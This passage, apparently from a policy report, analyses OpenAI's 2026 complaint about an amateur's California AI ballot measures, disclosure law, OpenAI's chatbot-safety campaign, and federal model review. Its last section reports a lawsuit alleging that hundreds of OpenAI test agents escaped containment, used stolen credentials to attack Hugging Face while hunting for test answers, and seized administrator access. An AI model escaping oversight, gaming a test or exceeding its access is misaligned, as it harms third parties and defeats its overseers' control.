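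She found that Ravine had knowingly misled the trademark office by claiming that Hub existed when he first applied and that people were using it. Hub came out months later, and the only comments in the image he submitted were from his own employee. She canceled his registration.

The rest depended on who had earned the right to a descriptive name. Under American law, a company can protect such a name only once the public associates it with that company (known as secondary meaning). The judge found that OpenAI's name had acquired this association by November 2022, when Ravine moved into image generation. By then Dall-E 2 had three million users, while one of Ravine's earlier tools had attracted at most 37 in the United States. The judge wrote that even if Ravine had used the name first, he could not extend it to a different kind of product after OpenAI had made it famous for that kind of product.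 She permanently barred him from using "Open AI" or open.ai for AI products. His lawyer criticized the ruling, and Ravine planned to appeal.

Ravine therefore had a recent grievance against OpenAI when Oldham filed his measures a little over four months later. Ravine's claim to have originated OpenAI's public-spirited mission also has something in common with the Public Benefit measure, which would have made companies keep their promises to serve the public. But dozens of California charities with no connection to Ravine had made similar demands of OpenAI. The measures would not have restored his trademark or paid him, and the Safety Commission measure would have regulated several companies with which he had no known quarrel.

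The investment is even weaker evidence of funding. Oldham's mother had put money into Ravine's work, so the only payment that OpenAI is known to have identified went from Oldham's family to Ravine. OpenAI needed evidence that Ravine or someone else had given money to Oldham's campaign. The investment does show that the families knew each other well enough to do business, and Ravine could have used that acquaintance to suggest an initiative, but nobody has to report a suggestion to the FPPC.

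### The same-day filing and CANI

OpenAI first became suspicious of CANI because Ramarao and Oldham filed their measures on the same day, December 1, 2025. The state numbered the three measures consecutively, 25-0032 to 25-0034. Oldham said he had never heard of CANI.

There were about 40 working days between the completion of OpenAI's restructuring on October 28 and the end of the year. If two strangers had each picked one of those days at random to file an initiative, the chance of their picking the same day would have been about 1 in 40. The real chance was probably higher, because the shared date, December 1, was the Monday after Thanksgiving, a natural time to send off something finished over a long weekend. The match was unusual enough to justify a question, but coincidences this unlikely are common.

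The consecutive numbers add almost no information beyond the fact that the initiatives arrived on the same day, since the Attorney General's office numbers initiatives in order. Ramarao and Oldham also both submitted new texts on January 5, 2026, apparently because it was the last day on which either could amend.

The contents of the measures are evidence against a joint plan. CANI's main concern was OpenAI's restructuring, which Oldham's measures apparently would not have undone. CANI would also have gained little from two extra initiatives that could confuse voters and compete with its own for donors and signature gatherers. OpenAI could reply that the extra filings cost only $2,000 each and would have forced it to prepare for three campaigns at once.

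CANI's public appeal for money supported OpenAI's broader worry. Ballotpedia reported in December 2025 that the website of Ramarao's campaign carried an open letter asking for financial support from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin and other wealthy people "in a position to act". Musk and Zuckerberg both run companies that compete with OpenAI, so the campaign was openly willing to take a competitor's money to pass a law against OpenAI.

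The letter is also evidence that the campaign did not yet have enough money. A group already funded by a billionaire would have less need to appeal to billionaires in public, although it might do so to find more or to hide the one it had. Ramarao's petition later fell short of the required signatures, which makes a rich secret backer even less likely. CANI could have afforded Oldham's filing fees without such a backer, but that is not evidence that it paid them.

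OpenAI's suspicions also do not form a single account. Anthropic, Ravine and CANI had different interests, and no public evidence shows that any of them worked together. OpenAI had found several people who might have wanted to use Oldham, which made it slightly more likely that somebody had but did not help identify who.

### Oldham's account of how he wrote the measures

Oldham told Politico that he had written both measures himself, without lawyers, consultants or other professionals, using chatbots for the legal details. He described himself as a "nobody" who had spent years working for his family's small boat-charter business and had once hoped to make films. He said he feared that "a big world of AI is a big world of zero accountability". He also said he had never planned a serious campaign and only wanted to see whether people liked the idea.

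The amended Safety Commission measure runs to 28 pages, with detailed fee schedules, appeal procedures and limits borrowed from constitutional law. A few years earlier, this would have made his account hard to believe, but by late 2025 a persistent amateur could produce that kind of text with a chatbot in a few days. The measure's length and legal vocabulary therefore no longer show that a law firm was involved.

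The mistakes in the text support him. One of the measure's triggers relied on AI tests that were already too easy for the leading systems, which an Anthropic employee who worked on AI systems would probably have noticed. A chatbot could easily have suggested the same tests, because they appear throughout several years of writing about AI. A political law firm would probably have caught some of the measure's gaps and contradictions, such as its inconsistent clauses on federal law.

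Oldham filed too late for a realistic attempt at the November 2026 ballot. This is weaker evidence of inexperience, because Ramarao filed on the same day with support from CANI, which had help from a prominent political law firm.

Some details are harder to reconcile with the idea that Oldham was casually floating a proposal. He filed two measures, though one would have been enough to draw attention to the issue. He or someone else paid $4,000 in fees, with little hope of a refund. At the end of the amendment period, he replaced one text with a more moderate version that was easier to defend in court. This suggests that he cared about the result or that someone was advising him, though he could have rewritten the text without an adviser by using a chatbot.

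The most useful fact would have been who paid the $4,000. Bank records could have shown this quickly, and it would have been better evidence about any hidden backers than family history.

### Which facts would have required disclosure

The Political Reform Act regulates contributions and spending. It does not require a proponent to list relatives, friends or people who share his opinions. The FPPC could have confirmed everything OpenAI had found out about Oldham's family without finding a violation:

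| If investigators had proved that | Would someone have had to disclose it? |
|---|---|
| Oldham's stepsister worked for Anthropic, or his mother had invested with Ravine | No, because neither fact is a payment to a campaign |
| A friend or relative had edited the text for free | No, because the Act exempts volunteer work |
| Oldham and CANI had agreed to file on the same day | No, unless one had paid the other's costs |
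| Someone else had paid a lawyer to write the text | Normally no, because the cost of drafting is exempt |
| Someone else had paid the $4,000 in filing fees | Probably, but only after petitions began to circulate |
| A company had paid an employee to help run the campaign | Probably, but only after petitions began to circulate |
| Someone had paid people to collect signatures | Yes, because circulation would already have begun |

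OpenAI's main obstacle was that reporting duties begin only when petitions circulate, and Oldham had apparently neither registered a committee nor started to collect signatures. That reporting rule dates from a 1976 opinion, and the Fair Political Practices Commission repeated it in a 2025 advice letter about a voter ID initiative.

Even if a competitor had secretly paid Oldham's fees, then, the payment would not yet have appeared in any campaign report. The missing reports were equally consistent with a hidden donor and with no donor, and in either case with full compliance.

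OpenAI could have challenged the agency's rule. According to text quoted in a letter from the Fair Political Practices Commission, the Act's definition of a measure covers a proposition that "is intended to be submitted to a popular vote", whether or not it qualifies for the ballot. An initiative arguably meets that definition on the day its proponent files it. OpenAI might have said that anyone who pays $2,000 for an official title and summary intends to put the proposal to voters.

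This reading has some support in the wording of the statute, but it would have been a poor basis for an enforcement case. The FPPC had given the public the opposite advice for half a century, and punishing someone who had followed it would have been unfair. Oldham could also have used the same wording in his defense. He said he had only wanted to raise awareness, so he might have argued that he never intended a vote, though his official filings would have weakened that argument.

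OpenAI could also have tried to show that circulation had begun. Oldham was free to start circulating petitions in early February. If he had started on February 4, already holding $2,000 or more of other people's money, he would have had to register a committee by February 14 and would have been nine days late by February 23. A photograph of someone collecting signatures would have greatly strengthened OpenAI's case, but no such evidence has become public. A signature drive would have been hard to hide, since it depends on approaching strangers.

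In 1978 someone asked the Fair Political Practices Commission whether a person who had paid the filing fee for an initiative, then $200, and changed his mind still had to submit a campaign statement. The rules at the time required proponents to submit one, but tied the due date to the period for circulating petitions. The rules have since changed, but early withdrawals still fit awkwardly into a reporting system built around circulation.

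CANI was in a different position because its initiative remained active. If Ramarao's campaign had raised enough money and begun circulating petitions, it would have had to register a committee and report its finances. A payment from that committee to Oldham might then have become public even though his petitions never circulated. OpenAI's suspicion about CANI was therefore the most likely of its suspicions to involve a disclosure violation. OpenAI would still have had to show that CANI paid for something, which the shared filing date did not do.

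Someone who complains to the FPPC does not have to prove the whole case in advance. The agency can demand records that a private company cannot, so it is reasonable to give investigators a lead to follow. But staff look for evidence of a violation before they open a case, and OpenAI had mostly supplied evidence of relationships. Its information about Oldham was more specific than the guesswork about CANI's donors a year earlier, since it could point to real people and connections. OpenAI still had no evidence of a payment and no clear answer to the rule on circulation.

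### The argument for knowing who pays

OpenAI's argument about what the law should require was stronger than its argument about what Oldham had done. Voters cannot study every initiative closely, and many judge a proposal partly by who is behind it. A law that burdens one company can greatly benefit its competitors. A voter who learned that a competitor had paid for the Public Benefit measure might still support it, but would have good reason to read it more carefully.

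It was also plausible that a competitor might get involved. Meta had asked California to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Musk had sued to block it. Both acted openly, so OpenAI could respond by pointing to their commercial interests. Bloomberg Law reported that in OpenAI's April 2026 letter asking two attorneys general to investigate Musk, Jason Kwon accused him of trying to take control of the nonprofit "for his personal gain". OpenAI could not respond this way to an anonymous donor, and CANI had given the public only a partial account of its funding while asking two of OpenAI's competitors for money.

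The lack of reporting before circulation also leaves room for abuse. A company could pay a private citizen to file an initiative against a competitor, let the competitor spend money on lawyers and polling, and have the citizen withdraw the initiative before anyone collected a signature. The company could also try to trade the withdrawal for a favorable bill in the Legislature, and the public might never learn who had paid the citizen.

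The gap matters less for a proposal like Oldham's, because OpenAI had little to fear from an initiative unless its backers paid for signatures, and the reporting rules would apply if they started paying. For a few weeks, however, a company in OpenAI's position could not tell a bluff from a well-funded campaign. The deadlines for the November 2026 ballot were close enough that a serious opponent would have wanted to start preparing at once.

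The same rules applied to OpenAI. Wolffe reported that in December 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the Sacramento Bee that the company was involved in an initiative of its own, a proposal on companion chatbots that competed with Common Sense Media's. OpenAI was more open about its role than CANI had been about its donors, but it made that role clear by answering a newspaper, before the FPPC's rules required campaign reports.

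Legislators could close most of the gap by requiring every proponent to declare, when filing, who paid the fee and who paid for the drafting. Oldham could have completed such a form in a few minutes, and a false answer would have given the FPPC something specific to investigate. California had no such requirement in February 2026.

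## The withdrawal and the charge of intimidation

Oldham withdrew both measures on Tuesday, February 24, 2026, apparently the day after OpenAI filed its complaint. According to SFist, he told Politico he had done so "due to threats and intimidation from primarily OpenAI". He had 160 of his 180 days left to collect signatures.

### The sequence of days

Ballotpedia instead dates the withdrawal to Thursday, February 26. That day, the Secretary of State's office notified county election officials that Oldham had withdrawn, in Hackeling's *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26045* (2026) for the Public Benefit measure and Hackeling's *County Clerk/Registrar of Voters (CC/ROV) Memorandum #26046* (2026) for the Safety Commission measure. Neither memo gives the date of his request. He probably asked on Tuesday and the office told the counties two days later, in which case both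 dates are right.

Oldham withdrew before the FPPC had to notify him of the complaint. If OpenAI filed on Monday, February 23, the regulation published by Justia gave the agency three business days, until Thursday, to notify him, and the agency could not have released the complaint to reporters before Wednesday. Any journalist who had a copy on Tuesday must have got it from someone else, most likely OpenAI. In a dispute about intimidation, the decision to give a complaint to the press may matter more than the decision to file it.

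Oldham's word "primarily" suggests that the complaint was not the only cause. Some of the pressure may have come from the people in AI policy who had been sending him questions.

### Oldham's explanation

Oldham told Politico the same week that he was an amateur who had written the measures with chatbots and had never planned a serious campaign. He said he withdrew because of the effect on other people. "I was naive," he said, adding that he did not want "any more negative consequences" from making an idea public.

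His concern for other people is easy to believe, since news coverage named his stepsister, who had no known part in the measures.

Oldham's conduct also fits his claim that he had no campaign. He apparently never formed a committee, and he dropped the measures without any known concession. An organized campaign would have had reason to bargain for a bill in the Legislature first.

But a front for a hidden donor might have withdrawn just as quickly. Oldham stopped before petitions circulated, so no campaign report would come due, which would have suited a secret backer as well as a frightened amateur. He also gave his account after OpenAI had accused him, when he had good reason to play down his ambitions.

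The bank records for the filing fees and Oldham's chatbot history could both test what he said, but neither has become public. The chatbot history might show the drafts developing before December 1 and again before he replaced one of the texts on January 5. A long series of dated drafts would be strong evidence that he wrote the measures himself, though someone else could still have suggested the idea.

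It is also unclear what Oldham meant by "threats". If he meant the complaint and the inquiries that preceded it, the dispute is about whether lawful pressure can amount to intimidation. A private threat would be more serious, but no evidence of one has emerged.

### The argument over intimidation

The first argument for Oldham's charge is the difference in resources. OpenAI could easily afford to have lawyers prepare a sworn complaint, while Oldham would have had to hire a lawyer or respond without one.

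An FPPC investigation can also last for years. In November 2022, a former union leader filed a complaint against Govern For California, a nonprofit that tries to counter organized labor's influence in the state capital. The FPPC cleared the group 26 months later, in January 2025, in a closure letter that CalMatters described as one paragraph long. In *Vindication For GFC*, the group wrote that it had spent "time, energy and money defending against a politically-inspired action". Govern For California had 16 chapters and an established place in state politics, and a private citizen with no organization would find such a wait much harder to bear.

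The FPPC cleared Govern For California because it had followed advice the agency gave it in 2020. Oldham could have made a similar defense based on the FPPC's published guidance about when campaign reports are due, though it would have been somewhat weaker because that guidance was general and not written for him. An experienced campaign lawyer would have known about this defense, but Oldham may not have.

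OpenAI's earlier conduct toward critics made the charge more believable. In October 2025, four months before the complaint, Nathan Calvin of Encode accused the company of using intimidation to undermine SB 53 (Goldman, 2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*). His accusation followed subpoenas that OpenAI sent to several nonprofits. But in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law, OpenAI also asked two attorneys general to investigate Musk, whom a letter was unlikely to frighten into silence. This suggests that OpenAI tends to take opponents of every size to the authorities rather than singling out weak ones, though the habit hurts weak opponents most.

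OpenAI's defenders can point out that Oldham had formally proposed laws, not just expressed an opinion, and that voters and the companies that would have to obey those laws had reason to ask who was behind them. OpenAI took its suspicions to an independent agency with no power to remove a measure from circulation. It had to sign the complaint under penalty of perjury, so it also took some legal risk. Oldham could have replied to the FPPC and kept collecting signatures.

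OpenAI responded publicly that measures that "can't be defended openly" do not belong on the ballot. This response did not address the charge of intimidation. OpenAI also assumed that someone other than Oldham was behind the measures, which it had yet to prove. Oldham had filed under his own name, and he defended his ideas in an interview with a national news organization. If he was telling the truth, the measures had no hidden sponsor who could have defended them.

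OpenAI's complaint was more personal because its evidence was weak. It had no suspicious payment to focus on, so it had to rely on Oldham's family ties. Once the complaint was public, reporters were bound to write about his relatives.

OpenAI had a less aggressive option. In 2025, months before the company complained to the FPPC, its lawyer Ann O'Leary wrote to CANI with questions about CANI's funding. A similar letter asking Oldham who had paid his filing fees might have settled the matter or produced a false answer that OpenAI could have used. It is not publicly known whether the company wrote to him first.

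Oldham probably did withdraw out of fear of what would follow, and OpenAI should have expected that a complaint and press coverage might scare someone in his position into withdrawing. That does not mean OpenAI filed the complaint for that purpose. Its suspicion of hidden donors was sincere enough to last almost a year, through one dismissed complaint. OpenAI's behavior after February 24 would be better evidence of its motives. If it kept pressing the FPPC for an answer even though the measures were gone, that would suggest it mainly wanted to identify a secret donor rather than to stop the measures. Nothing public shows whether it did.

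### How California law protects petitioning

The First Amendment and the California Constitution protect the right to petition the government. Oldham exercised that right by proposing initiatives, and OpenAI exercised it by reporting a suspected violation to a state agency. These guarantees mainly restrain the government, so they did not bar a private company from investigating Oldham or complaining about him.

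California's best-known protection against private pressure is section 425.16 of its Code of Civil Procedure, the anti-SLAPP law. SLAPP stands for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", meaning a lawsuit that burdens a critic with legal costs. A person sued for speaking or petitioning on a public issue can ask the court to throw out the claim at an early stage. The court decides in two steps:

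1. The defendant must show that the claim arises from protected speech or petitioning.
2. The plaintiff must then show that the claim has at least minimal merit, or the court strikes it.

The two sides normally stop exchanging evidence while the court considers the request, and a defendant who wins can usually make the plaintiff pay the legal costs. If OpenAI had sued Oldham for proposing the measures, he would have had a strong case for dismissal.

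But the law covers claims in court, and OpenAI filed its complaint with an agency, the FPPC, where the accused has no comparable way to recover legal costs from the accuser. Oldham's main protection was the FPPC staff's early review. If staff reject a complaint within three business days, they need not notify the accused. But Oldham would have had to wait for that review to benefit from it, and instead withdrew at once.

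OpenAI would have had much stronger protection if Oldham had sued over the complaint. It could itself have used the anti-SLAPP law. Section 47 of the Civil Code also generally bars lawsuits over statements made to a government agency to prompt an investigation, even malicious ones. The main exception is malicious prosecution, which requires, among other things, that the earlier proceeding ended in the accused person's favor. Lawmakers also removed the protection for knowingly or recklessly false reports to law enforcement agencies. Neither exception would have helped Oldham much, because he did not dispute the family ties that OpenAI described. He would probably have lost and had to pay OpenAI's legal fees.

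Section 47 gives less protection to statements made to reporters, but Oldham still could not have won a defamation case over any that were true.

Two other California laws deal with threats, but both require more than a complaint and bad publicity. The Bane Act lets people sue anyone who uses threats, intimidation or coercion to interfere with their legal rights. Speech alone does not violate it unless the speech threatens violence. The Elections Code makes it a crime to threaten petition circulators or their relatives with assault or property damage in order to stop a petition. Nothing public suggests that anyone made such threats against Oldham, who had apparently not begun to circulate petitions.

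California law therefore allowed both the initiatives and the complaint, and it offered Oldham no practical remedy for the pressure he described.

### What the FPPC did with the complaint

No FPPC decision on the complaint was publicly known as of early December 2026. The agency may have rejected the complaint, opened a case that is still pending, or opened one and closed it without attracting attention.

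Under the agency's normal schedule, staff were due to send OpenAI a first reply by March 9, two weeks after the apparent filing date, but they often take longer. According to the FPPC's *Executive Staff Reports* (2026), the agency received 99 sworn complaints in January and February and needed extra time for about 40, generally because the accused had asked for more time to respond. The FPPC's *May 2026 Executive Staff Report* (2026) lists 118 for March and April, about 31 of which needed extra time.

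In March and April, when a first decision on OpenAI's complaint was most likely, staff opened 152 cases and rejected 219 complaints and referrals. These totals include routine referrals from local officials about late paperwork, so they do not show how likely staff were to open a case on a complaint like OpenAI's.

If the FPPC opened a case, it could easily still be pending. At the end of 2025, the agency had more than 500 unresolved cases from 2024 or earlier, including 83 from 2022.

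After Oldham withdrew, the FPPC could still have pursued any violation committed before February 24, because its complaint rules do not require staff to drop a complaint when a proponent withdraws.

The withdrawal made a violation harder to find, because no campaign reports would come due. An FPPC enforcement official has also declined to pursue a complaint involving Governor Gavin Newsom because the communications appeared to come too early to relate to any "measure" as the Act defines it (Burton, 2025). That decision apparently relied on the rule for proposals that a legislature puts on the ballot, not the rule for initiatives, but it shows that timing alone can end a complaint during the first review.

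OpenAI and Oldham probably both know what the FPPC decided. When FPPC staff tell a sworn complainant what they intend to do, they normally send the accused a copy, though they can withhold it if it might jeopardize an investigation. OpenAI does not appear to have announced an investigation, though it would have had good reason to, since one would have made its suspicions more credible. Oldham had less reason to publicize a rejection, because he had said he wanted no more trouble.

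For these reasons, and because OpenAI had no known evidence of a payment, rejection seems the most likely outcome. The part of the complaint about CANI had a somewhat better chance because Ramarao's measure stayed in circulation until August.

Anyone can search the FPPC's *Complaint and Case Information Portal* by the name of the accuser or the accused. Starting five days after staff send notice of their decision, the portal shows whether they rejected the complaint, opened a case or added the complaint to an existing one. For closed cases, it also shows whether the agency found a violation. The public can request records that are missing from the website, so the FPPC's decision may be available even though nobody has reported it.

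## Regulation of AI companies after the withdrawal, March to December 2026

While OpenAI was asking who had paid for Oldham's measures, it was also paying for its own ballot campaign about chatbots and children. Readers can use that campaign to check whether OpenAI was as open about its own money as it wanted others to be.

### OpenAI's ballot measure on chatbots and children

In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of AI chatbots. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had co-sponsored it, and lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense then took the issue to voters, filing an initiative on October 22 that would have kept minors off some chatbots, banned smartphones during the school day and set damages for people harmed by chatbots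 or social media, Ballotpedia reports.

OpenAI filed a competing initiative in December. It mostly repeated a law that Newsom had already signed, which requires companies to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Under both initiatives, the one with more "yes" votes would win, according to CalMatters. Many voters who wanted to protect children would presumably have voted for both, so OpenAI could have blocked Common Sense's stricter rules without persuading anyone to vote against them. Critics called the filing manipulative.

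On January 9, 2026, the two sides dropped their separate initiatives and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would have required chatbot companies to estimate users' ages, apply protective settings to minors and undergo independent safety audits. It would also have banned advertising aimed at children and prohibited chatbots from simulating romantic relationships with them. In return, Common Sense gave up its proposed smartphone ban and its proposed ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk.

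Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company valued Common Sense's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense, said he would use any strategy that got protections into law.

OpenAI agreed to put at least $10 million into the campaign, according to two unnamed people cited by The Gentle Light. CalMatters reported in January that the measure would amend the state constitution and therefore needed 874,641 signatures, which would have cost about $13.2 million at the 2024 average price. A month later, LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* gave the requirement as 546,651, the number for an ordinary statute, so the sponsors had apparently changed the measure from a constitutional amendment to a statute. At the 2024 price, OpenAI's $10 million would have paid for that many signatures but left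 less than $2 million to win over voters.

#### The critics and the pause

In February two groups that had worked on earlier California technology laws, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, wrote to lawmakers opposing the measure. They argued that it protected children only from "severe harms", which it defined to exclude emotional distress, and that it would exempt AI companies from stronger laws already in force. John Bennett of CITED also objected that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without the other groups that had been lobbying for the same protections.

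Bennett also objected that changing the measure later would take a two-thirds vote of the Legislature. That requirement was more flexible than the usual rule for initiatives but much stricter than the rule for an ordinary bill, which legislators can amend by a simple majority. A company that expects public opinion to turn against it has good reason to make its preferred rules hard to change.

Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it. After Common Sense met with opponents that month, the sponsors put the measure on hold and began negotiating with the Legislature, according to the reference article *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*.

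Sponsors could still use a measure on hold as a bargaining tool by threatening to revive it if they disliked the Legislature's bill. In March the privacy group EPIC (2026) and a coalition of child-safety and technology-policy groups wrote to OpenAI asking it to withdraw the measure completely. They said the measure's protections were too narrow and that it limited families' ability to sue. They also objected to OpenAI writing its own rules while at least seven families were suing it over suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations linked to ChatGPT.

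#### The law that followed

The Legislature's bill was SB 1119, by Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) records that the Senate passed its version 39 to 0. An earlier analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, describes provisions for annual independent audits, reporting by the Attorney General, and lawsuits by public prosecutors and children harmed by violations.

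OpenAI supported the final bill. In an August 28 letter, OpenAI (2026) told Newsom that the bill built on the company's work, including its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". The letter lists seven requirements that OpenAI supported, such as age checks, audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. It does not mention lawsuits by harmed children, which had been a main point of dispute.

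The legislators who wrote SB 1119 called it "Adam's Law" and said it would give children the country's most comprehensive protections from chatbots, according to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*. Newsom signed the bill on September 10, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026).

OpenAI therefore went from lobbying against a children's chatbot bill in 2025 to endorsing one in 2026. The ballot measure probably contributed to this change by giving legislators a reason to act before the sponsors went to the voters. It also gave OpenAI a place in the negotiations. Proponents in California often use initiatives this way, but only if they can credibly threaten to pay for signatures. Oldham could not make that threat, and he got nothing for withdrawing.

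### Whether OpenAI disclosed its own role

OpenAI identified itself in the state's campaign records. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that the FPPC requires of some limited liability companies, traces the ownership of the OpenAI subsidiary involved in the campaign through a second company to Microsoft and an entity called OAI Corporation. The form also gives the campaign committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". Ann O'Leary signed the form under penalty of perjury on January 22, 2026, apparently before anyone had begun collecting signatures and a month before OpenAI complained about Oldham.

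In March the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities without telling them that OpenAI was involved. According to Gizmodo, the San Francisco Standard found that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that the coalition's website did not mention OpenAI. Some groups and individuals reportedly gave their support without realizing that they were joining an OpenAI campaign. Two groups later left the coalition.

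OpenAI could fairly say that it had disclosed more than CANI. OpenAI's name appeared in public state records for the committee, and the company had announced its partnership with Common Sense at a press conference. CANI named a few funders when OpenAI asked but never published a full list. OpenAI's complaints to the FPPC concerned disclosure to the state, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI broke the state's disclosure rules in its own campaign.

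But when Oldham withdrew, OpenAI had also argued more broadly for openness. A children's charity deciding whether to endorse a policy needs to know who is behind it as much as a voter does. The coalition withheld that information within weeks of OpenAI's complaint about Oldham. A busy charity that gets an email from a group with "Parents & Kids" in its name is unlikely to search a campaign-finance database before replying.

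California requires a committee to include its main sponsor's name in its own, but this did not stop the coalition from using a shorter name in public. By March the coalition was also trying to influence legislators, not voters, and lobbying has different reporting rules. A campaign that moves from the ballot to the Legislature can therefore no longer be subject to the rules that made its funding easiest to see.

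### Spending on elections by OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers

Much larger sums went into elections for Congress, where federal rules apply instead of California's. Most of this money passed through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the AI company Perplexity and other investors launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million, according to Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (2026). It opposes candidates who push for AI regulation without the industry's input. Public First Action, a nonprofit with affiliated super PACs, supports candidates who favor stronger safeguards. Its backers include Anthropic, which gave its support as a company, whereas OpenAI's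 link to Leading the Future is through Brockman.

In the June 2026 Democratic primary for a congressional district in Manhattan, Public First Action and other groups that favor safety rules spent $19 million to help Alex Bores, a state assemblyman and prominent supporter of AI regulation. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who won 39 percent of the vote.

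Neither side benefited from the result. Lasher pledged to pursue the same AI rules as Bores, whom Leading the Future had helped defeat. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. The two sides' spending may have had little effect on the outcome, since Lasher was the favorite and was helped by a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, New York's former mayor.

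By late June, AI-related super PACs had spent more than $50 million on 2026 elections. Groups that favor safety rules spent nearly $28 million, about two-thirds of it on the Manhattan race, and groups that favor lighter regulation spent $22 million. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians about what will happen if they take up AI regulation. On that view, Leading the Future might consider its $8 million well spent even though Lasher agrees with Bores.

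AI was still a low priority for voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although its importance had grown more than that of any other issue.

Anthropic's backing of Public First Action is some evidence against OpenAI's suspicion that Anthropic might have been behind Oldham. Anthropic was willing to support AI regulation under its own name and with large sums, which makes it harder to see why it would have needed an amateur with $4,000 in filing fees. This does not rule out a hidden role in California, because a company can fund some causes openly and others in secret.

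### Federal review of new models

Oldham wanted a state commission to see powerful models before their release. In June 2026, less than four months after he withdrew, the federal government set up a form of early review by executive order. The order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any licensing requirement.

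On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called the result a "de facto" licensing system (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

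That description is reasonable, because a developer that risks losing its best product if it refuses a review has little choice, whatever term the order uses for the arrangement. The 30-day period also falls between the 14-day and 45-day notice periods in Oldham's Safety Commission measure.

The federal system gives companies and the public fewer protections than his measure would have, since the measure would have required the state commission to justify any such delay in writing. In early November, the Trump administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information. Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that a nonprofit ethics watchdog sued for records of what it calls a "secret de facto regulatory regime". Federal officials can act faster under this system, but a developer cannot easily predict what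 they will object to, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors equally.

California's new laws of 2026 did not go as far. SB 1119 and the auditing laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, do not appear to require developers to get the state's permission before training or releasing a model. Ramarao's Charitable Trust measure failed in August, and by early December no new bill or initiative to license AI developers in California had attracted wide attention. Opponents of the companies turned to the courts instead.

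### The Attorney General's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court over the July cyberattack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped OpenAI's test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts the number of agents at about 700.

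The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test. It said they had accessed five customer datasets but no customer-facing models or applications.

The first of Bonta's two main claims is that OpenAI misled customers and the public by promising secure test environments and constant monitoring that it did not provide. He says that in the weeks before the attack, the company missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Such deceptive statements can violate California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

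His other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it interferes with rights shared by a whole community. Governments have long used this claim against polluters, and Oldham had also compared AI companies to polluters. To show that the danger continues, Bonta points to other intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including one into a foreign government's health database and another that gave them administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. He says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

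#### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

Bonta wants court orders to end the alleged violations and the nuisance. He also wants restitution, any profits OpenAI made from the violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the total would be $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each customer who saw a misleading promise, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion per defendant. The orders probably matter more, because they could change how OpenAI tests every new model.

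OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the incident, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated, saying it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

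Pusateri is right that OpenAI is not the only lab with this problem. Anthropic's models have also acted without authorization on outside websites, and Bonta did not sue Anthropic. But the attack on Hugging Face was unusually large, and Bonta's deception claim depends on whether OpenAI's own promises were true, which similar failures at a competitor would not change.

Bonta's office had negotiated the October 2025 agreement on OpenAI's restructuring, which he said would make safety a priority. The complaint's heading cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not that agreement. Most of the agreement's safety terms concern who controls the company and who can stop a release, and the models that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. Even with the agreement in place, Bonta had to issue subpoenas to find out what had happened.

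### The nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI companies

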